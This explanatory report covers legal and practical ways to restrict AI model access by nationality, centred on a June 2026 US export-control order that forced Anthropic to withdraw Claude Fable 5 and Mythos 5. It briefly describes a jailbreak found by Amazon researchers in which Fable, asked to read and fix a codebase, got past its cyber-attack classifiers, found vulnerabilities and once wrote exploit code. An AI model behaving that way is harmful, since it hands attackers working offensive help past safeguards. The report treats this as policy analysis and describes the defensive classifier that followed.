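# Enforcing nationality-based restrictions on access to AI models, for customers and lab employees

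## Who the restrictions cover and what they restrict

Nationality-based restrictions on artificial intelligence keep people of certain countries, or all foreigners, from using an AI model or working on one. Governments impose some of these restrictions by law, and AI companies adopt others themselves. US defence contractors, chipmakers, aerospace firms and research universities have for decades had to control which foreign colleagues may see which technical information, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The US government first used export controls to restrict access to an AI model in June 2026, according to Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two of its Claude models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality.

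To carry out such an order more precisely, a company has to know which fact about a person makes them "foreign" and exactly what it must keep from them, and neither is obvious.

### Five tests

The word "nationality" is often used for five different facts. Location is where the user is when using the model. Residence is where the user ordinarily lives. Citizenship is the legal tie to a country that a passport records. Immigration status is the right to stay that a country has granted a non-citizen. A US green card, for example, makes its holder a lawful permanent resident. Ownership is about who owns the user's employer, and especially where its ultimate parent company is headquartered.

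Suppose a US provider wants to keep "Chinese users" off its model, and an engineer with Chinese citizenship and a US green card lives and works in London for a French firm.

| Test | The engineer's case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Location | London | Admitted, until she opens her laptop on a visit to Shanghai |
| Residence | United Kingdom | Admitted, in Shanghai too |
| Citizenship | China | Barred everywhere |
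| Immigration status | US permanent resident | Admitted, if the provider treats green-card holders like US citizens |
| Ownership of employer | French firm | Admitted, unless the firm has a Chinese parent |

If the provider must instead keep out everyone who is not American, her location, residence, citizenship and employer all count against her, and only her green card counts in her favour.

The main US rules here are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of civilian items that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. Because the engineer has a green card, she is not a "foreign person" under the definitions BIS publishes. Her French employer may well be one, though, because the term also covers any firm neither incorporated in the United States nor organised to do business there. And if a US lab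 sends controlled files to the London office, that is an export in the ordinary sense, whoever opens them.

Actual rules use different tests, sometimes for the same people. Ownership decides the outcome in a rule on advanced chips that took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for such chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule therefore affects a German citizen at the Munich subsidiary of a Chinese group, but not a Chinese citizen at a French-owned firm. It concerns computing power and does not settle who may query a finished model. BIS has also written a broader ownership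 test, which would extend the restrictions on companies on its lists to firms that those companies own by half or more. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) delays that test until January 10, 2027.

Being in the United States can also determine whether someone counts as a US person. *United States person or U.S. person*, on CustomsMobile, reproduces a Justice Department regulation under which a citizen of a "country of concern" who is in the United States is a US person. Under the EAR's deemed-export rule, the same individual on a work visa is a foreign person. But for certain sections of the EAR, including the one that limits Americans' support for foreign weapons programmes, BIS defines "U.S. person" to include anyone in the country. A lab's lawyers therefore can't say whether a Chinese researcher on a visa is "a US person" without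 knowing which rule the lab is asking about.

### Three kinds of access

For most people who use an AI model, the restriction withholds API access, meaning the ability to send requests to a model on the provider's servers and receive answers (a chat website works the same way underneath). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that such a user never sees the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), its architecture or its source code. Because the weights stay with the provider, it can refuse a request or close an account, leaving the user with only the answers already received.

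Staff who work with an unreleased model may also only type requests and read replies, but internal models are typically more capable and less constrained than the public version. Some employees test how much dangerous help a model can give, for instance with chemical or biological weapons or cyberattacks. Just Security argues that such a test could give controlled information to the person running it, even if no rule controls the model itself.

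Possession of the weights or the source code is the most extensive form of access. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a private copy without the provider's filters or logs, and the provider cannot take that copy back. Few people inside a lab need this access, and no ordinary customer has it.

How many people a restriction affects depends heavily on whether it covers only the model's weights or any use of the running model. Rozenshtein observes that a control on weights alone would not affect API customers but would restrict Anthropic's own employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. A control on any use of the running model also affects the whole customer base. That is a far larger group, and a company is less likely to know who its customers are than who its employees are.

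### The deemed-export rule

Under the deemed-export rule in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States is an export, even if nothing crosses a border. "Technology" means information necessary to develop, produce, use, install, maintain or repair an item. Source code is the form of a program that people write and read. The rule expressly excludes object code, the form that a machine executes.

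A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item, by eye or otherwise, and the inspection reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange that information in speech or writing. A code review or an explanation at a whiteboard would therefore count if the content is controlled. Giving someone a password needs the same permission as giving them the material if the giver knows that an unauthorised release will follow.

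Being near a controlled item does not by itself count as a release. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that "potential access" is not one either. Under the regulations, a person who can reach only an encrypted file and cannot decrypt it has legally received nothing, provided that the encryption and storage meet stated conditions. A lab's foreign systems administrator can therefore maintain the disks that hold a model's weights without a release taking place, as long as the keys are kept elsewhere.

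Of the kinds of access above, the definition best fits access to weights and source code. It fits API use poorly because the customer sees only answers, although an individual answer might count as technology if it contained information necessary to build or use a controlled item. Lawyers disagree about how far that argument extends.

The deemed-export rule applies only to foreign persons. For individuals, BIS defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a "protected individual" under immigration law, which includes refugees and people with asylum. The rule therefore does not cover permanent residents (green-card holders), whatever passport they carry. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirm this for permanent residents and for naturalised citizens.

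Whether someone counts as a foreign person does not track danger very closely. A Canadian on a work visa is a foreign person, but an OpenAI engineer whom the FBI arrested in October 2026 was not, if the press account of his status is right. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*, a Washington Post article (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026), describes him as a Saudi national who had lived in the United States for more than a decade, held a green card, and allegedly planted a recording device in the company's headquarters. The accusation is unproven so far, but the company would not have needed a deemed-export licence to give a person with that status access to its technology.

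The law treats a release to a foreign person as an export to a particular country, and for people with more than one nationality, the choice of country can affect whether the release is restricted. The EAR use the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Someone who was born a Chinese citizen and later became a permanent resident of Canada counts as Canadian, even if they still hold a Chinese passport. If the person's status is uncertain, the employer can ask BIS, which weighs the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties.

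Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's parallel rules for military items, a release counts as an export to every country where the person is or was a citizen, or is now a permanent resident, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. The same colleague therefore counts as both Canadian and Chinese under ITAR, but only as Canadian under the other rules.

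Labs with offices abroad are also subject to a variant called the deemed reexport. If a London office shows controlled US technology to an Indian colleague, the law in principle treats this as a shipment from Britain to India. There are exceptions, including one that barely depends on nationality. Under certain conditions, a foreign office may share the technology with its regular employees if it screens them for "substantive contacts" with arms-embargoed countries. BIS lists these contacts as regular travel to those countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business relationships, a residence, and a salary. Under the rule, nationality "does not, in and of itself, prohibit access", but an employee with such contacts is presumed to be a risk.

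Large areas of AI work fall outside these restrictions. Technology and software are exempt once they are published, meaning available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. Weights that a developer posts for anyone to download and redistribute would ordinarily qualify. A manuscript sent to co-authors, reviewers or an open conference also qualifies if the aim is to publish it. Fundamental research is exempt too, if the researchers intend to publish the results and have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* note that this exemption covers a large segment of academic research.

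The exclusion for research intended for publication covers much less of the work inside a frontier lab. If a company decides to keep a result secret, the EAR applies to it again, and labs deliberately keep secret the weights and training methods they most want to protect. A researcher can discuss a forthcoming conference paper with a Chinese colleague on a visa, but explaining the unpublished method that made the experiment work may raise an export question in the same conversation.

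Coverage by the EAR does not by itself mean that anyone needs a licence. BIS states that some other provision must impose the requirement, which often depends on the item and the country. In January 2025 the Biden administration created such a provision for certain model weights by adding an entry to the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of items that BIS controls by type. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule behind the entry, and the November 2026 chip rule formally removed it, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS can now act mainly case by case, by notifying a company in an "is-informed" letter that it needs a licence for a stated kind of export. The June 2026 order took that form.

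### What the limits are for, and how to judge them

Four worries motivate these restrictions. The first is cyber misuse. In June 2026, US officials feared that users could bypass a model's safeguards and get working help with attacks. The second is military use by rival states, above all China. The third is distillation, in which a competitor sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of this. The fourth is theft of the weights or of the methods behind them. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes labs recruiting from the intelligence services to counter foreign spies, with OpenAI reportedly hiring from the CIA.

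Nationality is an imperfect proxy for these dangers, so even a perfectly enforced restriction can miss much of the harm. An attacker can have any nationality, including American. Military use depends on whom the user works for. Distillation requires a large number of queries and an organisation able to train a model on the results, so ownership and patterns of use are better clues than the citizenship of the person who opened the account. Theft requires access to the weights.

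To succeed on its own terms, enforcement has to admit few forbidden users, shut out few permitted ones, and keep expense, delay, and the loss of privacy and talent tolerable. Any one of these goals is easy to achieve alone. For example, switching a model off for everyone would keep out all forbidden users, but it would also shut out all permitted ones.

The difficulty of enforcement depends partly on how many users a ban covers. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 1,000 are forbidden, and its check misclassifies 1 per cent of forbidden users and 1 per cent of permitted ones. The check stops 990 forbidden users and admits ten, but it also rejects 9,990 permitted users, who make up about 91 per cent of everyone it rejects. If the ban covered all foreigners, and they made up 600,000 of the million, the same check would admit 6,000 forbidden users and reject 4,000 permitted ones. Real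 evasion is worse than these invented figures suggest, because a person whom the check has stopped can try again by another route.

How much error is tolerable also depends on the kind of access. One forbidden customer among millions who asks ordinary questions through an API does little damage, and the provider can close the account. If a forbidden person copies the model's weights, the provider can't undo it. This argues for the strictest checks on the few people with access to the weights, and much lighter checks on API customers, where each percentage point of error affects thousands of legitimate users.

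## The June 2026 order against Anthropic and its legal basis

The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic applied equally to employees who can access a model's weights and customers who can only send it questions. It took effect the evening it arrived. Anthropic had no way to obey it selectively, and lawyers still disagree about whether the department had the power to issue it.

### From release to shutdown

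Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and stop the model from answering when a request appears to seek help with a cyberattack.

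Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. According to *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico report that relies on unnamed officials, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the White House on June 11. A person familiar with Amazon's side said the administration had asked for feedback. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, then held tense calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. For about 24 hours, officials tried to persuade the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

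The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Its central requirement, quoted in a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026), was that Anthropic obtain a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Each licence would cover a particular transaction. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* adds that Anthropic was to apply through BIS's online portal, and that the requirement would last until BIS revised or rescinded it in another letter. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance, according to Freifeld and Shepardson's Reuters report, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

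Anthropic told the public that it had to suspend access for "any foreign national", but the letter's wording differs in two ways. The letter uses the term "foreign person", which excludes green-card holders and refugees, so Anthropic could not have sorted its users by passport alone. The letter also covers "any destination worldwide", which includes Americans abroad. If a reply from the model counts as an export, so does a reply to a US citizen in Paris. To block only the users the letter covered, Anthropic would have needed to know each user's location, citizenship and immigration status.

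Anthropic wrote afterwards that it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", and the order gave it no time to build one. The company might have faced penalties for admitting even one foreign user by mistake, but would lose only revenue and goodwill by turning away Americans. It therefore switched both models off for everyone that night, while its other models stayed available. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

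US businesses lost access to a three-day-old model without notice. One was Legion LegalTech, a start-up whose software drafts and manages legal cases. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion had a contract for Fable 5, was building the model into its product, and employs developers who work from Canada. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable* reports Legion's complaint that each day of the order disrupted its product and operations. A perfect nationality check at Anthropic would have let Legion's American staff keep using the model, but not its Canadian developers.

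Such a check would also have required work from customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies that use AI models to consider internal controls on their users' nationality. If a bank in Chicago bought 5,000 accounts, for example, only the bank could tell Anthropic which of the employees using them hold work visas.

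### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The government argued that Anthropic had refused to fix a serious flaw. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, said the controls were meant to make the company fix the jailbreak (ANI, 2026, *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI*). Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to the warning (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

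Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the results minor. On June 12, it said that the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. According to the company, Fable had found a few simple, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. On June 30, Anthropic disclosed that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The company had by then tried the same tasks on other models. Less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller and older models.

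This comparison is the best public evidence on either side. If an older, smaller model can do the same thing, withdrawing Fable takes little away from an attacker. But the evidence comes from Anthropic, the accused company, and covers only the examples in Amazon's report, so it can't rule out that someone could have extended the technique to Mythos's more dangerous abilities. Anthropic expects that researchers will eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, though it knew of none for Fable.

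The government published no evaluation of its own. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" of the model's dissemination and not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler, when pressed on whether BIS had done its own analysis, pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", though its statement is the only public evidence of this. If it is true, the department's own testers had a high opinion of the safeguards whose weakness was the reason for the order.

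It is harder to judge whether Anthropic refused to cooperate. In its two public statements, the company does not address the officials' claim that it had rejected a request to withdraw Fable. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before release and approved its deployment. Relations were already bad. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national-security blacklist. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Both a desire to punish Anthropic and a real fear about the model could have motivated the order.

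On June 14, cybersecurity executives and experts from companies including Nvidia and Adobe sent Lutnick and Cairncross an open letter asking them to lift the controls. Reuters counted more than 80 signatories, and the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026), counted more than 100. The signatories wrote that the Mythos models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good", and that many of them regularly used other models for the same work. They also believed Chinese models were only months behind. An order that deprived American defenders of the models for weeks might therefore have helped adversaries more than it hurt them. This argument depends on how much better Mythos is than its rivals, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any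 other model.

### How the restrictions ended

Lutnick undid the order in two steps.

| Date of letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Anthropic needs a licence for all foreign persons and all destinations abroad | Same |
| June 26 | No licence needed for listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees | No change |
| June 30 | No licence needed | No licence needed |

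The June 26 letter allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick named them in an annex and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports. Access now depended on a person's employer rather than their nationality, so a French engineer at a company on the list could use Mythos 5 before Anthropic restored service to an American at a company left off it.

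Under the partial exemption, Anthropic's foreign employees regained permission to use Mythos 5 on June 26, but the licence requirement for Fable 5 remained in place for another four days, even though Fable is the same model with more safeguards. A likelier reason than any difference in danger is that officials were still negotiating Fable's return to the public and left everything about it for the next letter.

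In the third letter, dated June 30, Lutnick told Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, that the company no longer needed a licence for either model, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Fable returned for users worldwide on July 1. Mythos remained restricted, but under an arrangement between Anthropic and the government instead of a licence requirement.

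Anthropic made one technical change, training a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the service tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic admits that the new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

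The company also promised to give designated government agencies early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that the agencies could test both before a broad release. It promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and notify officials, share its threat reports before publication, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. According to DW, which cites the June 30 letter as seen by Reuters, the conditions for lifting the controls included a promise to detect and address security risks proactively. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026).

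None of the published terms requires Anthropic to find out a user's nationality. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick justified the withdrawal by citing "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. In export law, "diversion" means that goods end up with someone who should not have them. But the published changes to Fable concern what the model will do for any user. A Russian intelligence officer with a false identity had the same chance of opening an account on July 1 as on June 11, but would have found that one technique no longer worked. The dispute began over a safeguard and ended when Anthropic strengthened it. In between, the government used the rule about foreigners to get the model withdrawn.

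### Military intelligence and "emerging technology"

Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, which BIS can send without the published proposal and comment period that normally precede a general rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often as a forerunner to a public rule. No previous letter had covered every foreign person in the world.

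Lutnick cited two legal grounds in the letter. One was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence for an item if there is an "unacceptable risk" that it will be used by, or diverted to, military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Reuters reports that Lutnick named this concern in the letter. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the concern some factual basis.

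It is hard to justify restricting all foreigners everywhere under a section about military intelligence in a few countries. Harvard Law Review calls the choice of section odd for this reason, and adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. The government could answer that an intelligence officer in Moscow can pose as a consultant in Lisbon, and that if Anthropic can't tell the two apart, only a block on everyone abroad removes the risk. Rozenshtein says a blanket ban would need a preventive justification, namely that the existing guardrails are insufficient.

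That answer has some merit as an objection to a check by country, but it would also justify much broader restrictions. A spy who can pose as a Portuguese consultant can also pose as an American or pay one to open the account, and the letter left Americans in the United States free to use the model. The same reasoning would support a worldwide licence requirement for almost any useful software with an online sign-up page. A court might well ask why section 744.22 identifies particular users and countries if BIS can disregard both whenever identification is difficult.

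Lutnick also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR. The provision authorises interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. It has no list of countries, so it fits a worldwide order better than his other ground. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the power before.

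The statute also requires the department to complete an interagency and public-notice process before it identifies a technology as emerging (§ 4817(b)(2)(B)). In a June 18 letter, House members Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed that process and, if not, on what basis it could skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Their twelve questions also covered the evidence for a military-intelligence risk, whether other public models had the same abilities, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, and who decides when access returns. They asked for answers by June 26.

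Kessler gave a partial answer at the July hearing. The order had not gone through interagency review, and Kessler said that it did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review licence applications, but BIS does not necessarily consult them in the same way before sending an is-informed letter. That may be right for is-informed letters in general, but it does not settle the members' question about the extra steps that Congress attached to § 4817. If the department relies on that section for its worldwide reach, it can't easily cite the practice under a different section to avoid those steps.

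Both grounds also depend on a model being something the EAR can control. The Biden administration's 2025 rule applied to model weights, whereas Lutnick's letter named the "Claude Mythos 5 Model" and the "Claude Fable 5 Model". Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. To count as "technology", a model would have to be information for making or using some other item, and the letter did not identify one. An engineering drawing of a missile part is clearly information for making that part, but it is less clear what item Fable as a whole is information for, since it also drafts contracts and corrects homework.

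### Whether a prompt and a reply are an export

Even if Fable is a controlled item, the licence requirement applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers of it. When a customer in Toronto types a question, Anthropic's computers produce a reply and send it to Toronto, but the model stays where it is. The government's case against ordinary customers depends on treating that exchange as an export of the model. For foreign customers inside the United States, the exchange must count as a "release" of the technology under the deemed-export rule.

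Commerce's legal basis is strongest for the model weights. Rozenshtein calls them the technology in its most literal form, and giving them to a foreign employee probably is a release. But a control on weights alone would not have applied to customers, and Rozenshtein adds that it could have been counterproductive because it might have barred some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak.

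The main obstacle to applying the order to customers is BIS's own record. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026. An agency can reinterpret its rules, but US courts generally expect it to acknowledge the change and give reasons. In his letter, Lutnick seems simply to have assumed that the power already existed.

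Harvard Law Review expects the government to reply that if enough questions can extract a model's abilities, a practice called distillation, then access to the model might be equivalent to a release of it. Anthropic would have trouble dismissing this worry, since it has itself complained of distillation. The essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software, where the deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code, yet BIS does not treat handing over object code as a release of the source. By the same reasoning, access to a model probably shouldn't count as a release just because someone could laboriously extract its abilities.

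The analogy is good but imperfect. Reverse engineering a program mostly yields that program, while distillation can transfer general abilities to a rival's model at a fraction of the original cost. That difference could be a reason to change the rule, but it is a weaker argument that the rule already covers access, especially for the many users who will never ask enough questions to distil anything.

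Rozenshtein offers a theory that avoids the problem of access by treating the individual answer as the controlled item. Under this theory, if the EAR already cover certain tools for cyberattacks, and Fable gives a foreign user instructions for building one, then the answer is "information necessary" for developing a controlled item, and the user has plainly received it. Harvard Law Review replies that Lutnick's letter did not mention answers or name the items they might help to build. The letter also restricted access before any answer existed, and BIS does not count potential access as a release.

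The answers theory seems to be the best basis for controlling what ordinary customers do, but it supports a much narrower order than the one Anthropic received. It would justify stopping Fable from giving foreign users working exploits, but not refusing a Dutch accountant's questions about spreadsheets, unless dangerous answers were so easy to obtain that no filter could stop them. A company could satisfy the narrower order with a classifier that blocks dangerous answers for everyone, without checking nationality, which is roughly how the dispute ended.

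Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay agree more than their conclusions suggest. Writing on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein called the legal framework "at least" plausible on its face but considered it "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export. The Harvard essay, written with access to the letter, calls that reading a considerable stretch. Neither piece credits the government with a strong argument for controlling every use of the running model. Based on the published arguments, the order was probably defensible for foreign staff with access to the weights but probably unlawful for most customers, and customers were by far the larger group.

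Another possible defence for Anthropic was the exemption for published software. Harvard Law Review considers it plausible because Fable was so widely available. But nobody outside Anthropic can obtain Fable itself, let alone pass it on. The defence is also hard to reconcile with the much stronger argument that customers never receive the model, though a lawyer could plead the two in the alternative.

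Other statutes would not clearly have given the government a stronger legal basis. Sanctions law can more easily cover remote access, since the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud services. But the statute behind most sanctions, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Harvard Law Review also considers a 2019 executive order on communications technology but finds that it concerns imports. Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly course within the EAR, in which BIS could publish a control in a holding category for new technologies and state the technical thresholds that trigger it. Developers would then know in advance which models concern the government.

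### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering a bill to give BIS the power that Lutnick relied on in his letter. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Its sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, had brought it up under a fast procedure for bills with broad support (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill mainly targeted Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in data centres abroad because they can't buy them. According to Crowell & Moring, BIS did not regard providing cloud computing as an export at the time, and the bill would authorise it to regulate remote access, issue licences and impose penalties.

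Opponents of the June order treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacked the power, since the House would otherwise have had no reason to grant it. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm an existing power, and a vote in one chamber in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. The announcement by the Senate sponsors, Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden, says only that the existing act "does not explicitly address" remote access (Office of Sen. McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025), which leaves room for the view that it covers remote access implicitly. BIS's own opinions are stronger evidence, because they show how the agency read its rules for more than a decade.

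The House text would provide much of the authority needed for an order like the one in June. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Lawler, 2026) defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network connection to access a controlled item that is physically somewhere else. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. If a model counts as an item, an API request fits this definition well. The definition does not require the user to be abroad. A Canadian on a work visa in San Francisco who queries a server in Virginia would be using remote access, as would a colleague in Toronto.

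The bill would not help a company find out who is foreign, and it could make the problem more pressing because the definition includes access on a "negligent" basis. It keeps the existing intent standard for criminal cases, but a provider that had made no effort to identify its users might find it harder to defend itself against a civil penalty. The bill would also require the Secretary to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations on remote access and their economic effects. That requirement might not have changed much in June, because the committees would have no veto and a private letter to one company might not count as a regulation.

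The Senate version may not cover models. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, by the think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate version's definition of cloud infrastructure services is too narrow even to control rented chips. A model behind an API is even further than rented chips from what people usually call infrastructure. After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. On June 29, the day before the controls on Anthropic ended, Lawler offered the full text again as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

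### From an order to a threat

The only known court challenge to the order ended before the court could settle whether access is an export. Legion LegalTech sued in the federal court in Washington on June 23, asking the judge to vacate the order and signalling that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). According to the summary of the complaint in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, and that the government had exceeded its powers under both the Export Control Reform Act and the sanctions statute. The controls ended a week later. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion.

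The timing shows why such orders are hard to test in court. The government can cut off a model in an evening and lift the order before a judge has heard the arguments. The developer also has strong reasons to negotiate instead of suing, because it loses customers each week the model is offline and needs the same officials' goodwill for its next release.

The order influenced other companies even though the government sent no second letter. On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners that the government had approved. Mayer Brown, without naming the company, quotes the developer as saying that it was limiting the release at the government's request, as a "short-term step" towards broader availability. Axios reports that OpenAI called the government's reviews unsustainable. The formal framework for such reviews, an executive order of June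 2, is voluntary and invites developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release.

In July, Kessler explicitly connected the voluntary framework to the export controls. Representative Ami Bera asked what would happen if the next developer chose not to come forward. Kessler replied that developers are now aware of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model if they stay outside the framework. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration increasingly makes policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, questioned whether Congress should fund more enforcement before examining the agency's policies. Kessler expected more rules on frontier models but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security".

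In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, said in an interview for The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael cited past limits on encryption exports and on foreigners' use of certain technologies as precedents. He gave Anthropic as the example, saying that the company had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours.

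On this account, the restriction on foreigners is a penalty for companies that don't cooperate. The threat is strongest when a company can't block only its foreign customers, because it then loses its American customers too. A developer that could reliably separate the two groups would have less to fear from such a letter, and the government would get a restriction that did what its text required.

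BIS's next major step on AI was the interim hardware rule of November 2026. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as a response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. The rule did not settle whether answering a foreigner's question is an export, so a developer that receives another letter like the June 12 letter will again have to decide within hours whom it can safely keep serving.

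## Blocking by location and the problem of VPNs

Blocking by location is probably the fastest way for an AI provider to shut out foreigners, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each already keep a list of supported countries and refuse service elsewhere. A company that received another letter like the one in June could shorten its list to the United States the same evening. The provider would still have to infer where each user is, and users can often mislead it.

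### What counts as being in a supported country

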